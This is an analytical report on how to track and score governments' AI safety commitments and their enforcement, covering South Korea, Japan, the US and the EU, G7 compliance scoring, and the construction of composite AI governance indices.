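South Korea's AI Framework Act has applied since 22 January 2026. The ministry can investigate companies, order corrections and impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far below the EU's maximum. The government has announced a grace period of at least a year for fines. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) describes a first year of guidance ahead of punishment, which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has presented as a reference for other countries. AWS sells AI services and so has an interest in gentle enforcement, though a new regulator may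 well learn more from companies that aren't afraid of it.

There's also doubt about whom the Act binds. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that at a November seminar, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that screens loan applications with its own AI. Because the bank provides its customers with loans, not AI, it could argue that it isn't an AI provider and needn't tell applicants about the screening. Kang didn't conclude that such banks are exempt, but wants the definitions tightened to rule out that argument. The duties on the most capable models apply even more narrowly. A model must pass a computing threshold ten times the EU's and meet two other conditions, on how advanced and how risky it is. If few models meet all three, the ministry could enforce those duties perfectly and still have almost no enforcement cases to report.

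New policy activity in Korea hasn't closed these gaps. According to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 21 July has public agencies consider AI products first when they buy, and supports people who struggle to use AI. In August the government announced ethics principles with three core values and seven guidelines. Experts quoted in Lee's *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (2026) compared them to a declaration of values. A tracker that counts events would count the Act, the amendment and the principles as three Korean steps in 2026, but only the Act created safety duties.

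Japan's purchasing guideline has no legal force over developers in general, yet Schwab and colleagues coded every one of its provisions as mandatory in wording. A supplier that ignores the check sheets risks losing the contract. Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister but includes no fines. It isn't among the five Japanese instruments in the study, presumably because it concerns AI in general. A tracker that records only legal status would rank the Act above the guideline, which is the wrong order for a company that sells to ministries.

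The US federal framework for testing advanced models, which the June 2026 executive order set up, is voluntary. California's law is binding. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't set a test that a model must pass. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The state's emergency services office will start publishing summaries of the incident reports in 2027. The entry for penalties should be "unknown" until someone has searched the attorney general's cases.

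### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Its first deadlines followed on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

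The Accord is difficult to classify because companies made the promises and a government received them. Only a government's own undertakings count as national AI safety commitments, so the companies' promise about auditors doesn't count as an American one. If the administration has taken on writing the minimum standards, that part does count, and the date to check it is 31 January.

Schwab and colleagues exclude company promises because companies have no mandate to govern, except where following a voluntary code gives a company a formal presumption that it complies with a binding law. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, like the Accord, but Article 55 of the AI Act still binds companies that refuse to sign, and following the code is one way to demonstrate compliance. By contrast, a company that left the Accord would have no federal duty to test. The Federal Trade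 Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so breaking a public promise might have legal consequences, but that power predates the Accord and wasn't designed for AI safety.

On the eight variables, the Accord is announced and has a text, deadlines and a task force, but no legislature has enacted it. Nobody could have broken it by 5 December, because the first deadline was still more than three weeks away. Still, it promises outside auditors, which is more than most governments ask for. Of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 allow companies or agencies to assess themselves and only 30 allow for an independent third party. The audits' value will depend on who sees the findings and whether auditors can report bad news about the companies that pay them.

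In 2023 the Biden administration collected voluntary commitments from AI companies. Jennifer Wang and colleagues later scored 16 of those companies on what they had publicly disclosed, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 52 percent and the highest was 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 percent. Some companies may do more than they disclose, particularly on security, but the scores vary enough that a tracker shouldn't treat a signature as evidence that the company kept its commitment.

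A sensible entry would put the Accord in a separate table of company promises, listing each company, the government that received the promise, each deadline, and later the outcome. Adding it to the American total would make the United States look as if it had bound itself, but leaving it out would miss what is probably the most specific set of dated AI safety promises in the country.

### When laws and practice diverge

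Human rights researchers have faced the same problem for much longer. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared treaty ratification with actual records in 166 countries over several decades, on subjects such as torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries with poor records ratified treaties about as readily as others, and sometimes more so. In several areas, ratifying countries had worse records than she would have expected from their other characteristics. Hathaway's explanation was that ratifying brings a government immediate approval, while weak monitoring means that it faces few consequences for failing to comply. The approval may even reduce the pressure for real change.

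Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks disputed the finding, arguing that her data couldn't support conclusions about what treaties cause. Christopher Fariss later pointed out that monitors have become stricter and better informed, so a government that behaves as it did in 1980 gets a worse score today. After he adjusted for this, ratification was associated with better practice. AI trackers should expect a similar problem. A country that starts inspecting developers will discover violations that its neighbors never look for, so its inspections would worsen any score based on known violations.

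*Sham Constitutions* (David Law and Mila Versteeg, 2013) scores constitutions on the rights they promise and governments on the rights they respect, then compares the two. A "sham" constitution promises many rights, but its government respects few of them. A "modest" one promises few rights, but its government respects many. Promise and practice match in the other two types, at a high level in "strong" constitutions and a low level in "weak" ones.

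Their method would transfer well to AI, but a country with no commitments can't break any, so judging countries only by the gap between their commitment and enforcement scores would favor those that promise nothing. The EU, with 26 binding provisions, could easily have a larger gap than Switzerland, which has none, even if people in the EU were safer. Trackers should publish the two scores side by side and avoid ranking countries by the difference. Enforcement scores barely exist so far, since few AI rules have been enforceable for even a year.

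### Whether non-binding commitments should count

A tracker limited to binding rules would leave out most of what governments have written about AI safety. In the middle-power study, it would drop 297 of the 382 provisions and leave none for Japan, Kenya or Israel. Some of the dropped provisions work. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies at first resisted a recommendation on AI transparency from Chile's consumer agency, but that chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. Banks that ignore the Central Bank of the UAE's non-binding guidance on AI put their licenses at risk. Non-binding texts can also be early drafts of later laws, so excluding them hides where a government is heading.

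Non-binding promises are so easy to make that nearly every government makes them. Faveri and Bhasin found support for ethical AI in 68 of the 74 national strategies they coded, so measuring that support does little to distinguish countries. They also warn of "ethics washing", where governments adopt the language without following through. Hathaway's argument raises a further worry, that giving credit for easy promises makes demanding ones less likely. A Canadian expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed said that Canada's voluntary AI code carries little weight because the major developers haven't signed it.

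The Chilean, Emirati and Canadian cases differ in whether somebody already had power over the people addressed. The central bank can revoke licenses and the consumer agency oversees the companies it writes to, but the Canadian code depends on signatures. It is therefore useful to record what could happen to someone who ignores a non-binding text. Schwab and colleagues did part of this, finding 32 recommendations that come from bodies with enforcement powers and expect the addressee to comply or explain. Adding these to the 85 binding provisions raises the share with some force from 22 percent to about 31 percent. Even this larger group leaves out Japan's purchasing guideline, because its provisions are written as requirements and get their force from contracts.

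The case for including non-binding commitments is therefore stronger, provided trackers count them separately from binding ones. A tracker can record, in separate fields, each provision's legal status and the likely consequence of breaking it, such as a fine, a lost license, a lost contract or none. Users who care only about law can then filter for binding provisions. Trackers should always state which kinds of commitment a headline number includes.

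### What zero fines can mean

By early December 2026, nobody had announced a fine on a model developer under the EU, Korean or Japanese rules, but for different reasons. Japan's rules provide for no fines, Korea has suspended its fines, and the EU had only had the power to impose them for four months. Past cases suggest that is too short a time to draw any conclusion. The first large fine under the EU's data protection law, against Google, came eight months after the law took effect, and the first under its Digital Services Act, against X in December 2025, came two years after the Commission opened the case.

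Even after many years, a zero would be ambiguous. The expected number of fines depends on four things:

expected fines = companies × share that break the rule × chance of detection × chance that detection leads to a fine

Suppose that two countries each have 50 companies under a testing duty.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that break the rule | 1 (2%) | 20 (40%) |
| Chance of detection in a year | 80% | 2% |
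| Chance that detection leads to a fine | 50% | 100% |
| Expected fines in a year | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Country A has good compliance and an attentive regulator, while country B has widespread violations and a regulator that rarely checks for them. The chance of a year without a fine is still similar, at 60 percent in country A and about 67 percent in country B. Researchers can't distinguish the two countries by counting fines or by comparing the size of the fines available.

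Counting inspections can show the difference between the two countries. If each regulator accurately inspected 20 companies chosen at random, country A's would find no violations about 60 percent of the time, while the chance of finding none in country B would be less than one in a million. Finding none wouldn't prove full compliance, since a sample of 20 would miss every violator about 7 percent of the time if five of the 50 companies were breaking the rule. But it would be far better evidence of compliance than the absence of fines. Regulators rarely choose at random, though. They follow complaints and news reports, so the share of inspections that find a violation will overstate how common violations are. A tracker should therefore record how the regulator selected its targets.

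Evidence of enforcement is scattered across regulators' annual reports, court records, company disclosures, lawyers' newsletters and the press. Some of it will never be public, because authorities often settle matters by letter. Reporters use "investigation" for anything from an informal inquiry to a formal proceeding. For each check, a tracker can record the date, the type of action, the rule involved, the outcome, and whether the source is the authority, the company or a journalist. For the EU, the entries so far would be a round of information requests in August, which a lawyer for providers described, and an investigation in October, which a news outlet reported. The most informative additions would be how many companies received the August requests and how many gave answers that led the Office to ask for access to a model.

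## Scoring whether governments keep summit promises

Researchers can check whether governments kept a summit promise by comparing its text with what each government did over the following year. Counting inspections and fines can't show this, because summit promises rarely come with a regulator. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has made such comparisons since 1996, and sister groups now do the same for the G20 and BRICS. All three use the Global Governance Program's manual, which tests a sentence's verb to determine whether the sentence counts as a commitment.

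### From communiqué to percentage

G7 leaders made 148 commitments at their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which has the latest results, covers 20 of them. The research group takes a sample because its volunteers can't follow every promise. Its executives, student leaders and partner institutions rank the commitments and choose as many as they have people to assess. The manual calls for a representative set, with at least two commitments from each of the summit's priority themes and at least one from every document that contains commitments. Secondary criteria are practical, such as whether members could comply within a year and whether reliable information exists.

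The monitoring period runs from one summit to the next, minus a few weeks for editing. For Kananaskis it ran from 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026. Analysts use online sources and give priority to government press releases, followed by international organizations and then major news outlets. They give each member one of three scores:

| Score | When a member receives it |
|---|---|
| +1 | It complied fully or almost fully |
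| 0 | It complied partly, or its work was still in progress |
| −1 | It made no progress, or acted against the commitment |

The group averages the scores and converts the result:

percentage = (average score + 1) / 2 × 100

An average of +0.50 therefore becomes 75 percent, and −0.38 becomes 31 percent. The G7 received the second score for a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets. Five members scored 0 and three scored −1, so none fully complied, but a reader could easily take 31 percent to mean that the G7 delivered nearly a third of what it promised. A score of 50 percent is also ambiguous, because it could mean that every member partly complied or that half fully complied and half did nothing. The group publishes each member's score, so readers can check which.

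### One promise about AI at work

At the 2024 G7 summit in Apulia, Italy, leaders promised to try to make AI a source of "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" at work. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gives the guideline that analysts wrote for this promise. It defines the main words, mostly from dictionaries, and lists examples of strong and weak actions. Strong actions include funding research on how AI will change jobs and setting up retraining programs, while weak ones include attending meetings, consulting unions and expressing support. A member needs four strong actions for a +1. One to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones, earn a 0. A member that promotes AI at work without doing anything for inclusion scores −1.

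Canada's entry lists 27 dated items and ends with a score of +1. The items include a fund of up to CAD300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing power, and grants to technology companies, one of which monitors avalanches with drones. The entry doesn't mark which items are strong, so readers can't check the number of strong items. One CAD200 million regional program appears in four items because ministers announced it separately for different parts of the country. If analysts counted by item, that program could meet the threshold by itself.

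France received a 0. Its entry opens with a joint statement by G7 science ministers, an AI training module for finance ministry staff, a reaffirmation at a meeting of G7 labor ministers, and a partnership with Canada. The joint statement and the partnership also appear in Canada's entry. Based on the guideline's examples, the training module is a strong action and the other three are weak, so these items alone would justify a 0.

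A threshold of four actions favors governments that announce their programs in many small steps. It also fits poorly with the manual's instruction to judge the cumulative effect of all of a member's actions.

### Nine AI promises, none on testing

The seven other members, counting the European Union, all scored +1 on AI at work, so the average was 94 percent. Members averaged 88 percent on each of the two 2025 commitments about adopting AI. Japan and the United States complied only partly on AI for small firms, and Japan and Britain complied only partly on AI for energy systems. The average across all 20 commitments from 2025 was 80 percent, the lowest since at least 2020.

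Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, lists every AI commitment that G7 leaders have made since their first in 2018. Leaving out those on quantum technology, there are about 105. Combining the list with the latest reports gives nine that the group has scored, including two on digital divides that don't themselves mention AI:

| Summit | What leaders promised | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Promote retraining for new jobs | 75% |
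| 2019 | Continue exploring ways to share AI research and best practices | 100% |
| 2021 | Rally partners around a human-centric approach to AI | 94% |
| 2023 | Have ministers set up the Hiroshima AI Process | 100% |
| 2024 | Make AI at work inclusive | 94% |
| 2024 | Work towards closing digital divides | 94% |
| 2025 | Work with emerging and developing countries to close digital divides | 94% |
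| 2025 | Sustain investment in AI adoption by small firms | 88% |
| 2025 | Adopt AI in energy systems and supply chains | 88% |

Of the nine promises that analysts scored, two concern adoption, two concern work and skills, two concern digital divides, and three concern international cooperation. None commits governments to test models, regulate developers or respond to incidents. The Hiroshima AI Process comes closest because it later produced a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI, but the scored promise was only to start the talks.

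The group had safety commitments to choose from in 2024, when leaders promised to deepen coordination between their AI institutes, partly to reach a shared understanding of risk management, and to build on the results of that year's AI summit in Seoul. It had fewer in 2025. Kirton, who directs the group, counts 21 of the 24 AI commitments from 2018 as dealing with risks, but only eight of the 47 in the 2025 statement on AI. Even those eight include a promise to help small firms use AI that respects personal data and intellectual property. Kirton counts only five AI commitments among the 195 made at the G20's 2025 summit in Johannesburg, which the United States did not attend, and describes most of the five as unambitious.

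Kirton reports average compliance of 92 percent on AI, compared with 78 percent for all subjects since the G7 began, and concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. That 92 percent is the average of the first four rows of the table. Adding the other five leaves it at about 92 percent, but the group didn't choose these nine commitments at random, so they can't show how governments treat the other 96 or so. They also give no information about promises to make AI safe.

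The wider digital results are less clear. Scott, the group's legal director, reports an average of 74 percent for 22 digital commitments in *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation*, but also gives 72 percent as the lowest average for any summit, and 100, 97 and 94 percent for 2000, 2023 and 2024. These figures can't all be right. Even if those three summits supplied one commitment each and the other 19 averaged 72 percent, the overall average would be above 75. Scott's interim average for the six digital commitments from 2025 was 83 percent, which had risen to about 91 percent by the final report.

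### Action that was already planned

The manual generally excludes anything a member did before the summit, with two exceptions. A member that had already done everything the promise requires, such as ratifying a treaty, scores +1 as long as it doesn't reverse course. The group reasons that the member could have backed out, so staying in is a choice, and that the leaders presumably meant to bind only those who hadn't yet acted. Money from a budget announced shortly before the monitoring period also counts, on the assumption that the government will spend much of it during that period. Analysts should look for proof of the spending, but may instead explain why it is very likely.

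Canada's score for AI at work benefited from these rules. The regional program and the computing fund both came from a CAD2.4 billion package the government announced in April 2024, two months before the Apulia summit. The same package paid for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 and which the analysts also credited as a way of protecting workers. Canada would probably have done this without the promise. The group doesn't claim that the promise caused these actions, and its manual doesn't require proof that a summit caused an action. Its scores measure whether governments' conduct matches the text, which is a weaker finding than "compliance" suggests.

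The first exception gives sensible results for safety law. If G7 leaders promised to make developers test their most capable models, the EU would score +1 for leaving the AI Act's testing requirement in place and could lose the point by repealing it. A separate mark for action taken since the promise would let readers tell the EU apart from a country that passed a new law.

The second exception is riskier because governments also describe their plans as results. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), presents G7 members' "existing and planned" AI investments as evidence that they are carrying out their 2025 promises. An analyst who relied on such a list could give governments credit for unspent money.

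The method does detect reversals. In the interim report on the 2024 summit, which covered actions up to December, the United States scored 95 percent. It scored 75 percent in the final report, which extended to May 2025 and so included the first months of the Trump administration.

### Whether easy promises score higher

A high average score is weak evidence of good faith if governments can earn points by promising little. The group has tested this by using the verbs in commitments to grade their ambition. For the 1996 summit, ambitious commitments averaged 78 percent and unambitious ones 60 percent. Kokotsis, the group's research director, found a smaller gap for energy commitments, 86 percent against 81 percent.

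The manual reports a much larger gap for 2025, with average compliance of 78 percent for ambitious commitments and 35 percent for unambitious ones, but the 35 is an error. The group halved the scores of the eight unambitious commitments to calculate an "ambition-adjusted" average, and the manual presents the halved figure as the members' actual compliance. Even the eight commitments with the lowest interim scores averaged 57 percent, so no eight of the 20 could have averaged 35. The overall average of 75 percent implies about 70 percent for the unambitious group, a gap of only eight points.

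Weak verbs don't seem to raise scores, but verbs are a poor guide to how hard a promise is to keep. "Promote" earns a high grade for ambition, yet the guideline for a 2025 promise on quantum skills, which van Nieuwstadt and Goheen reproduce, counts support for old efforts as promotion and doesn't require a new initiative.

Vagueness probably matters more. In 2025 all eight members scored +1 on promoting investment in quantum technology, supporting biodiversity, improving border management and continuing to work with partners on infrastructure. Almost any program on those subjects would count as compliance. The lowest score went to the minerals roadmap, a specific product that members either had or hadn't delivered. Some specific promises do score well, such as a 2024 promise to lend Ukraine about $50 billion by the end of the year, on which every member scored +1. Still, an AI safety promise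 to "strengthen cooperation on AI risks" will probably score better than one to "publish a testing standard by June", even if the second does more good.

### Who gives the scores

Volunteers write the reports, and the group receives no direct funding for them. The 2025 report was led by two co-chairs, Goheen, a fourth-year undergraduate, and van Nieuwstadt, who had previously worked on two summits as an analyst. Each member's entry on a commitment normally has one named analyst, so a strict analyst can make a country look worse, as a strict coder can in an AI tracker.

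The group invites comments from governments and the public and will change a score if new evidence appears. That helps catch missing facts, but the manual's chapters on scoring don't describe a test in which two analysts score the same member independently. Such a test would need one of the chance-corrected statistics, because analysts would often agree by chance when most scores are high. Of the 160 scores for 2025, 106 were +1, 45 were 0 and nine were −1. Two analysts who assigned scores at random in those proportions would agree 52 percent of the time.

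The explanatory text of the quantum skills guideline gives a partial score for one strong action, but its scoring table requires at least two strong actions or three weak ones. Analysts could therefore score the same evidence differently depending on which they followed, so agreement between them can't be assumed.

The manual also gives conflicting instructions for missing evidence. One chapter tells analysts to score a member −1 if they exhaust their sources and find nothing, but the report template tells them to leave that member out of the average. If six members scored +1 and analysts found no evidence for the other two, the average would be 75 percent under the first rule and 100 percent under the second.

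The −1 rule penalizes governments whose actions are hard for the analysts to find. The manual's suggested sources for Japan are mostly English-language pages, and they still include the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which Japan replaced in 2001. Japan came last in 2025, with 65 percent. Its government may have done less, and some analysts may read Japanese, but a second search in Japanese would help show whether the analysts missed anything.

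Even the number of promises is uncertain. The group's publications put the Kananaskis total at 148, 149 or 150, and *G7 France: The Évian Summit* gives 150. For 2023, Kirton lists 54 digital commitments and Scott lists 37.

### Applying the method to the AI summits

The method has already been used beyond the G7, G20 and BRICS, on a 2007 Caribbean summit and a 2011 UN meeting about chronic diseases. It could also cover the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026).

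Much of the Bletchley Declaration would fail the verb tests. Its 28 countries and the EU encouraged companies to be open about dangerous capabilities, which is advice to others, and looked forward to meeting again, which the manual explicitly excludes. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, which would probably count as a commitment.

A guideline for that promise might treat opening or funding a research institute as a strong action and attending a workshop as a weak one. The next summit, in Seoul, came less than seven months later. Canada had announced money for its safety institute by then but hadn't opened it, so it would probably have scored 0 for work in progress. The institute opened before the Paris summit and would have earned +1 if the countries had renewed the promise in Seoul. The same policy would produce two scores, depending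 on when the summits were held. A fixed 12-month period after each summit would be fairer, though it would overlap with the next summit's period.

Refusals to sign would be a bigger problem. Every G7 member is a party to the communiqué, but countries can choose whether to join an AI summit declaration. According to Kirton, 62 countries, the EU and the African Union accepted the Paris statement, while the United States and Britain rejected it. A method that scores only promises would record nothing for those two, and a country could protect its average by refusing demanding texts and signing easy ones. A tracker should list "did not sign" as a separate result and show how many declarations each country signed beside its average.

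The scoring would also take a lot of work. The 2025 report takes 671 pages to justify 160 scores, or about four pages each. At that rate, scoring one promise for all 64 Paris signatories would take about 270 pages, with evidence in dozens of languages. If analysts also applied the −1 rule for missing evidence, governments that publish little online would score worst, whatever they had done.

An average score across the four summits would mean little, because their purpose changed. Bletchley was the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. Safety promises would need to be scored separately from promises on access and adoption, or a government could offset neglect of safety with progress on the others.

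### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD.AI Index (OECD, 2026), published in February, measures national AI capabilities and tracks how far countries have implemented the OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI. It combines existing indicators from the organization's policy observatory with new ones. The G7 Research Group assesses what a government did after making a promise, whereas an index of this kind mainly shows where a country stands.

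A country that had excellent laboratories and plenty of computing power before 2019 could rank higher on capabilities than one that started with almost nothing, even if the first has done little since and the second has doubled its research budget. The second country would have done more to follow the Recommendation. Comparing several editions of the index would show which country is improving, provided the indicators stay the same.

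The choice of text matters even more for safety. The Recommendation includes five principles for trustworthy AI, one of which covers robustness, security and safety. It also makes five recommendations to governments, on research, the wider AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The OECD built the index around the recommendations to governments. Rules on testing or incident reporting could count under the policy environment, but they would be a small part of a total that also covers research and skills, so a government could get a high score through investment alone.

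The two projects also differ in independence. The G7 Research Group is separate from the governments it scores, though it relies heavily on their press releases. The OECD wrote the Recommendation with its member governments, and national contact points supply many of the entries in its policy inventory. If the index uses those entries, governments provide part of the evidence for their own scores. Researchers using the index to study safety should look for the individual indicators on rules and oversight and check who reported each one.

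## Combining codes into country scores

To combine dozens of measures into one score per country, index builders decide which indicators to include, how to put them on a common scale, how to handle missing data, and whether a high score in one area can make up for a low score in another. Any of these decisions can change the countries' ranking, even if every underlying code is correct.

### Choosing indicators

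An indicator affects a ranking only if countries differ on it. In the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024), which covered 19 topics, countries scored highest on international cooperation. Most did well there by citing their adoption of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all 193 member states adopted in 2021. Giving nearly every country credit for this raises their totals but barely changes their order. An indicator for supporting ethical AI would also have little effect on the ranking, because nearly all national strategies express that support.

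Overlapping indicators have too much influence on a country's score. A government that passes one testing law may earn points for having an AI policy, addressing safety, naming a regulator and placing binding requirements on companies. WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025*, a ranking from the UN's intellectual property agency, limits this effect by treating two closely correlated variables as a single indicator.

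An index's name is a poor guide to what its indicators cover. The title of *全球人工智能治理指数（2026）* (2026), by 全球人工智能创新治理中心, a center at Fudan University in Shanghai, translates as "Global AI Governance Index", but the subtitle adds "Global South perspective and capacity building". A country's rank in an index with that theme may depend very little on whether it requires developers to test their models.

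### Rescaling

Indicators come in different units, such as a count of provisions or a yes-or-no answer, so index builders usually convert them all to a scale from 0 to 100. The most common formula gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value) × 100

One country with an extreme value can push the others close together at the bottom of this scale. WIPO's team deals with extreme values by capping them or taking logarithms. The next table shows the results of all three methods for binding provisions. The counts for the EU and Brazil come from Schwab and colleagues, and the country with five provisions is invented.

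| Binding provisions | Standard formula | Capped at 18 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 (EU) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 18 (Brazil) | 69 | 100 | 89 |
| 5 (invented) | 19 | 28 | 54 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The invented country's score ranges from 19 to 54 for the same five provisions. The logarithm gives more weight to a country's first few provisions than to later ones, which seems reasonable for law because the first duty to test a model probably protects people more than the twentieth.

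The standard formula also makes each country's score depend on the other countries in the index. If a new country joined with 52 binding provisions, Brazil's score would fall from 69 to 35 even if its own provisions stayed the same. Fixed endpoints avoid this. An index builder could define 100 as binding duties in all four of the areas that Schwab and colleagues studied, and that definition would stay the same when countries were added or removed.

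### Filling gaps

Suppose a country scores 80, 60 and 40 on three indicators and has no data for a fourth. Counting the missing score as zero gives an average of 45, leaving the indicator out gives 60, and filling the gap with a regional average of, say, 20 gives 50. Where many countries have similar scores, the 15-point difference between the first two methods could move the country dozens of places in a ranking.

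Scoring missing data as zero penalizes countries whose records are hard to find. *Case studies of AI policy development in Africa*, a critique of AI readiness indices, argues that gaps in source data hide real policy achievements by African governments. Leaving out missing indicators instead benefits a government whose weakest area is the one without data.

The AGILE Index, a comparison of national AI governance that began in 2023, estimates missing values from a country's past trends and from correlations between indicators. This is reasonable for something like research output, which changes gradually. It works badly for law, because a country either has a testing duty or doesn't, and an estimate of 60 gives a country without one most of the credit for having it. WIPO is stricter and leaves out of its index any economy with less than 66 percent of the data for either half.

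Lawyers Hub reports 4,320 scored observations for the Africa AI Governance Index, exactly 80 indicators for each of 54 states, so no scores appear to be missing. Its fellows may well have found evidence for every observation, but a low score could still reflect either a confirmed absence of what the indicator measures or thin evidence.

### Weighting and averaging

Take two invented countries. Country A scores 90 on stated commitments and 20 on binding law, and country B scores 50 on both.

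| Rule | Country A | Country B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 55 | 50 | A |
| Average, 30% commitments and 70% law | 41 | 50 | B |
| Geometric mean (square root of the product) | 42 | 50 | B |
| Lower of the two scores | 20 | 50 | B |

The rules differ in how far promises can make up for missing law. In an equal-weight average, ten extra points for promises always make up for ten missing points for law. In the 30/70 average, promises can still make up for missing law, but at a worse rate, and even a perfect 100 for promises would raise A's score only to 44. In a geometric mean, the rate depends on the country's scores. At A's scores, one more point for law is worth about four and a half more points for promises, and this ratio grows as law gets weaker. Under the last rule, promises cannot make up for missing law at all.

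With a weighted arithmetic mean, country A comes first whenever stated commitments carry more than about 43 percent of the weight. The correct weight depends on what the index is for, so it can't be calculated from the data. An index of whether developers have to test their models should not let promises compensate much for missing law, which favors the geometric mean or a heavy weight on law. An index of where governments are heading could reasonably let promises count for more.

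In a geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole score zero. Japan, Kenya and Israel, which have none of the middle-power study's binding provisions, would all score zero, however much guidance their ministries had written. Index builders usually avoid this by setting a minimum score, but the result then depends heavily on the minimum chosen. A country with 90 for promises and no binding law would get about 9 if the minimum were 1, and 30 if it were 10.

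An indicator's influence depends on how much countries differ on it as well as on its weight, so published weights can mislead. Suppose every country scores between 80 and 95 on stated commitments, while scores on binding law run from 0 to 100. If the two indicators are weighted equally, stated commitments can separate two countries by at most 7.5 points in the combined score and binding law by up to 50, so binding law would largely decide the ranking.

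### Three indices

| | Global Index on Responsible AI (2026) | Africa AI Governance Index (2026) | AGILE Index (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 135 | 54 | 40 |
| What it covers | AI policy and its implementation, civil society, enabling conditions | Strategy, implementation, infrastructure, talent and other areas | AI development, governance environment, policy instruments, effectiveness |
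| Who supplies the evidence | One local expert per country | 97 fellows, scoring their home countries | The project's researchers, from published documents and data |

The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, published the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI in July 2026. Its press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, describes five subject areas, only one of which is trust and safety. The others are public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, and labor. South Korea scores 47.69, below the Kyrgyz Republic at 51.64, although South Korea's Framework Act contains a testing provision. This ranking may be right for human rights and AI in general, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know about safety testing.

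The evidence in the 2026 edition covers November 2023 to September 2025, so it leaves out anything governments did in 2026. South Korea's Framework Act had passed by September 2025 but hadn't taken effect.

The Global Center on AI Governance checks its experts through recruitment, training and review. According to its *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), more than 1,000 people applied to join the research network, and the center appointed researchers, country coordinators and global reviewers. Reviewers can catch an answer that the evidence doesn't support, but probably not an expert who grades harshly. Having experts rate invented cases, as V-Dem does, would reduce that problem.

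The center reports more than 100,000 data points in its annual report but more than 68,000 in its press release. The larger figure may include answers that the center didn't use in its analysis.

The first edition's weights can be worked out from Georgia's results. IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results*, from a Georgian transparency organization, gives the country 28.30 for government frameworks, 7.93 for government action, 16.69 for the work of non-state groups and 17.83 overall. Weights of 40, 40 and 20 percent, in that order, are the only combination in steps of five points that reproduces the overall score exactly. Georgia's score for frameworks therefore made up for much of its low score for action. A geometric mean with the same weights would have given it 15.3 overall.

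Adams and colleagues also adjusted the first edition's scores using World Bank and Freedom House data on factors such as corruption, the rule of law and freedom of expression. Two countries with identical AI policies could therefore get different scores. The adjustment is a sensible guess at whether a government will carry out its policy, but it means the total partly measures the general quality of government. For the second edition, researchers looked directly for evidence of implementation and found it in only 55 percent of cases where a framework was active.

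Lawyers Hub links each observation in its Africa index to evidence and describes the index as fully auditable. Readers can use the links to challenge a single score, though they would still need a margin of error to judge a state's total. The index's name is easily confused with that of the African AI Governance Index, a separate index from a Ghanaian foundation that, according to Kessben Online, also has 80 indicators and eight pillars. The Ghanaian index gives strategy and regulation 15 percent each, so a strategy can count for as much as a law.

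The AGILE Index started with 14 countries in February 2024 and covered 40 in its 2025 edition. One of its four pillars measures how developed a country's AI is, which isn't a commitment. The OECD's AI index also mixes national capability with policy.

### Why neighboring ranks may mean nothing

In the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI, Nigeria scores 45.93 and New Zealand 45.81. The press release gives no uncertainty range for either score. The index has 68,000 data points, or about 500 per country. If a country's score were the percentage of "yes" answers to 500 yes-or-no questions, each answer would be worth 0.2 points, and changing one could reverse the order. The real formula is more complicated, but a gap of 0.12 points is still tiny compared with any plausible disagreement between experts.

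A simple model shows how large the error could be. Suppose an index averages 80 indicators equally, and experts score each one 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. Suppose also that a second expert would give the same score on 85 percent of indicators, which is fairly good agreement for judgments about policy, and would be one step higher or lower, at random, on the rest. The difference between two countries' totals would then have a margin of error of about three points, and Nigeria would be indistinguishable from South Korea, Singapore and China as well as New Zealand.

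Random errors partly cancel out as builders add indicators, but errors from an expert's habits don't. If Nigeria's expert had been strict enough to mark a fifth of the indicators one step lower, the country's total in this model would fall by five points, whether the index had 80 indicators or 800. If its actual score were five points lower, Nigeria would fall behind Egypt, at 41.26, and lose first place in Africa.

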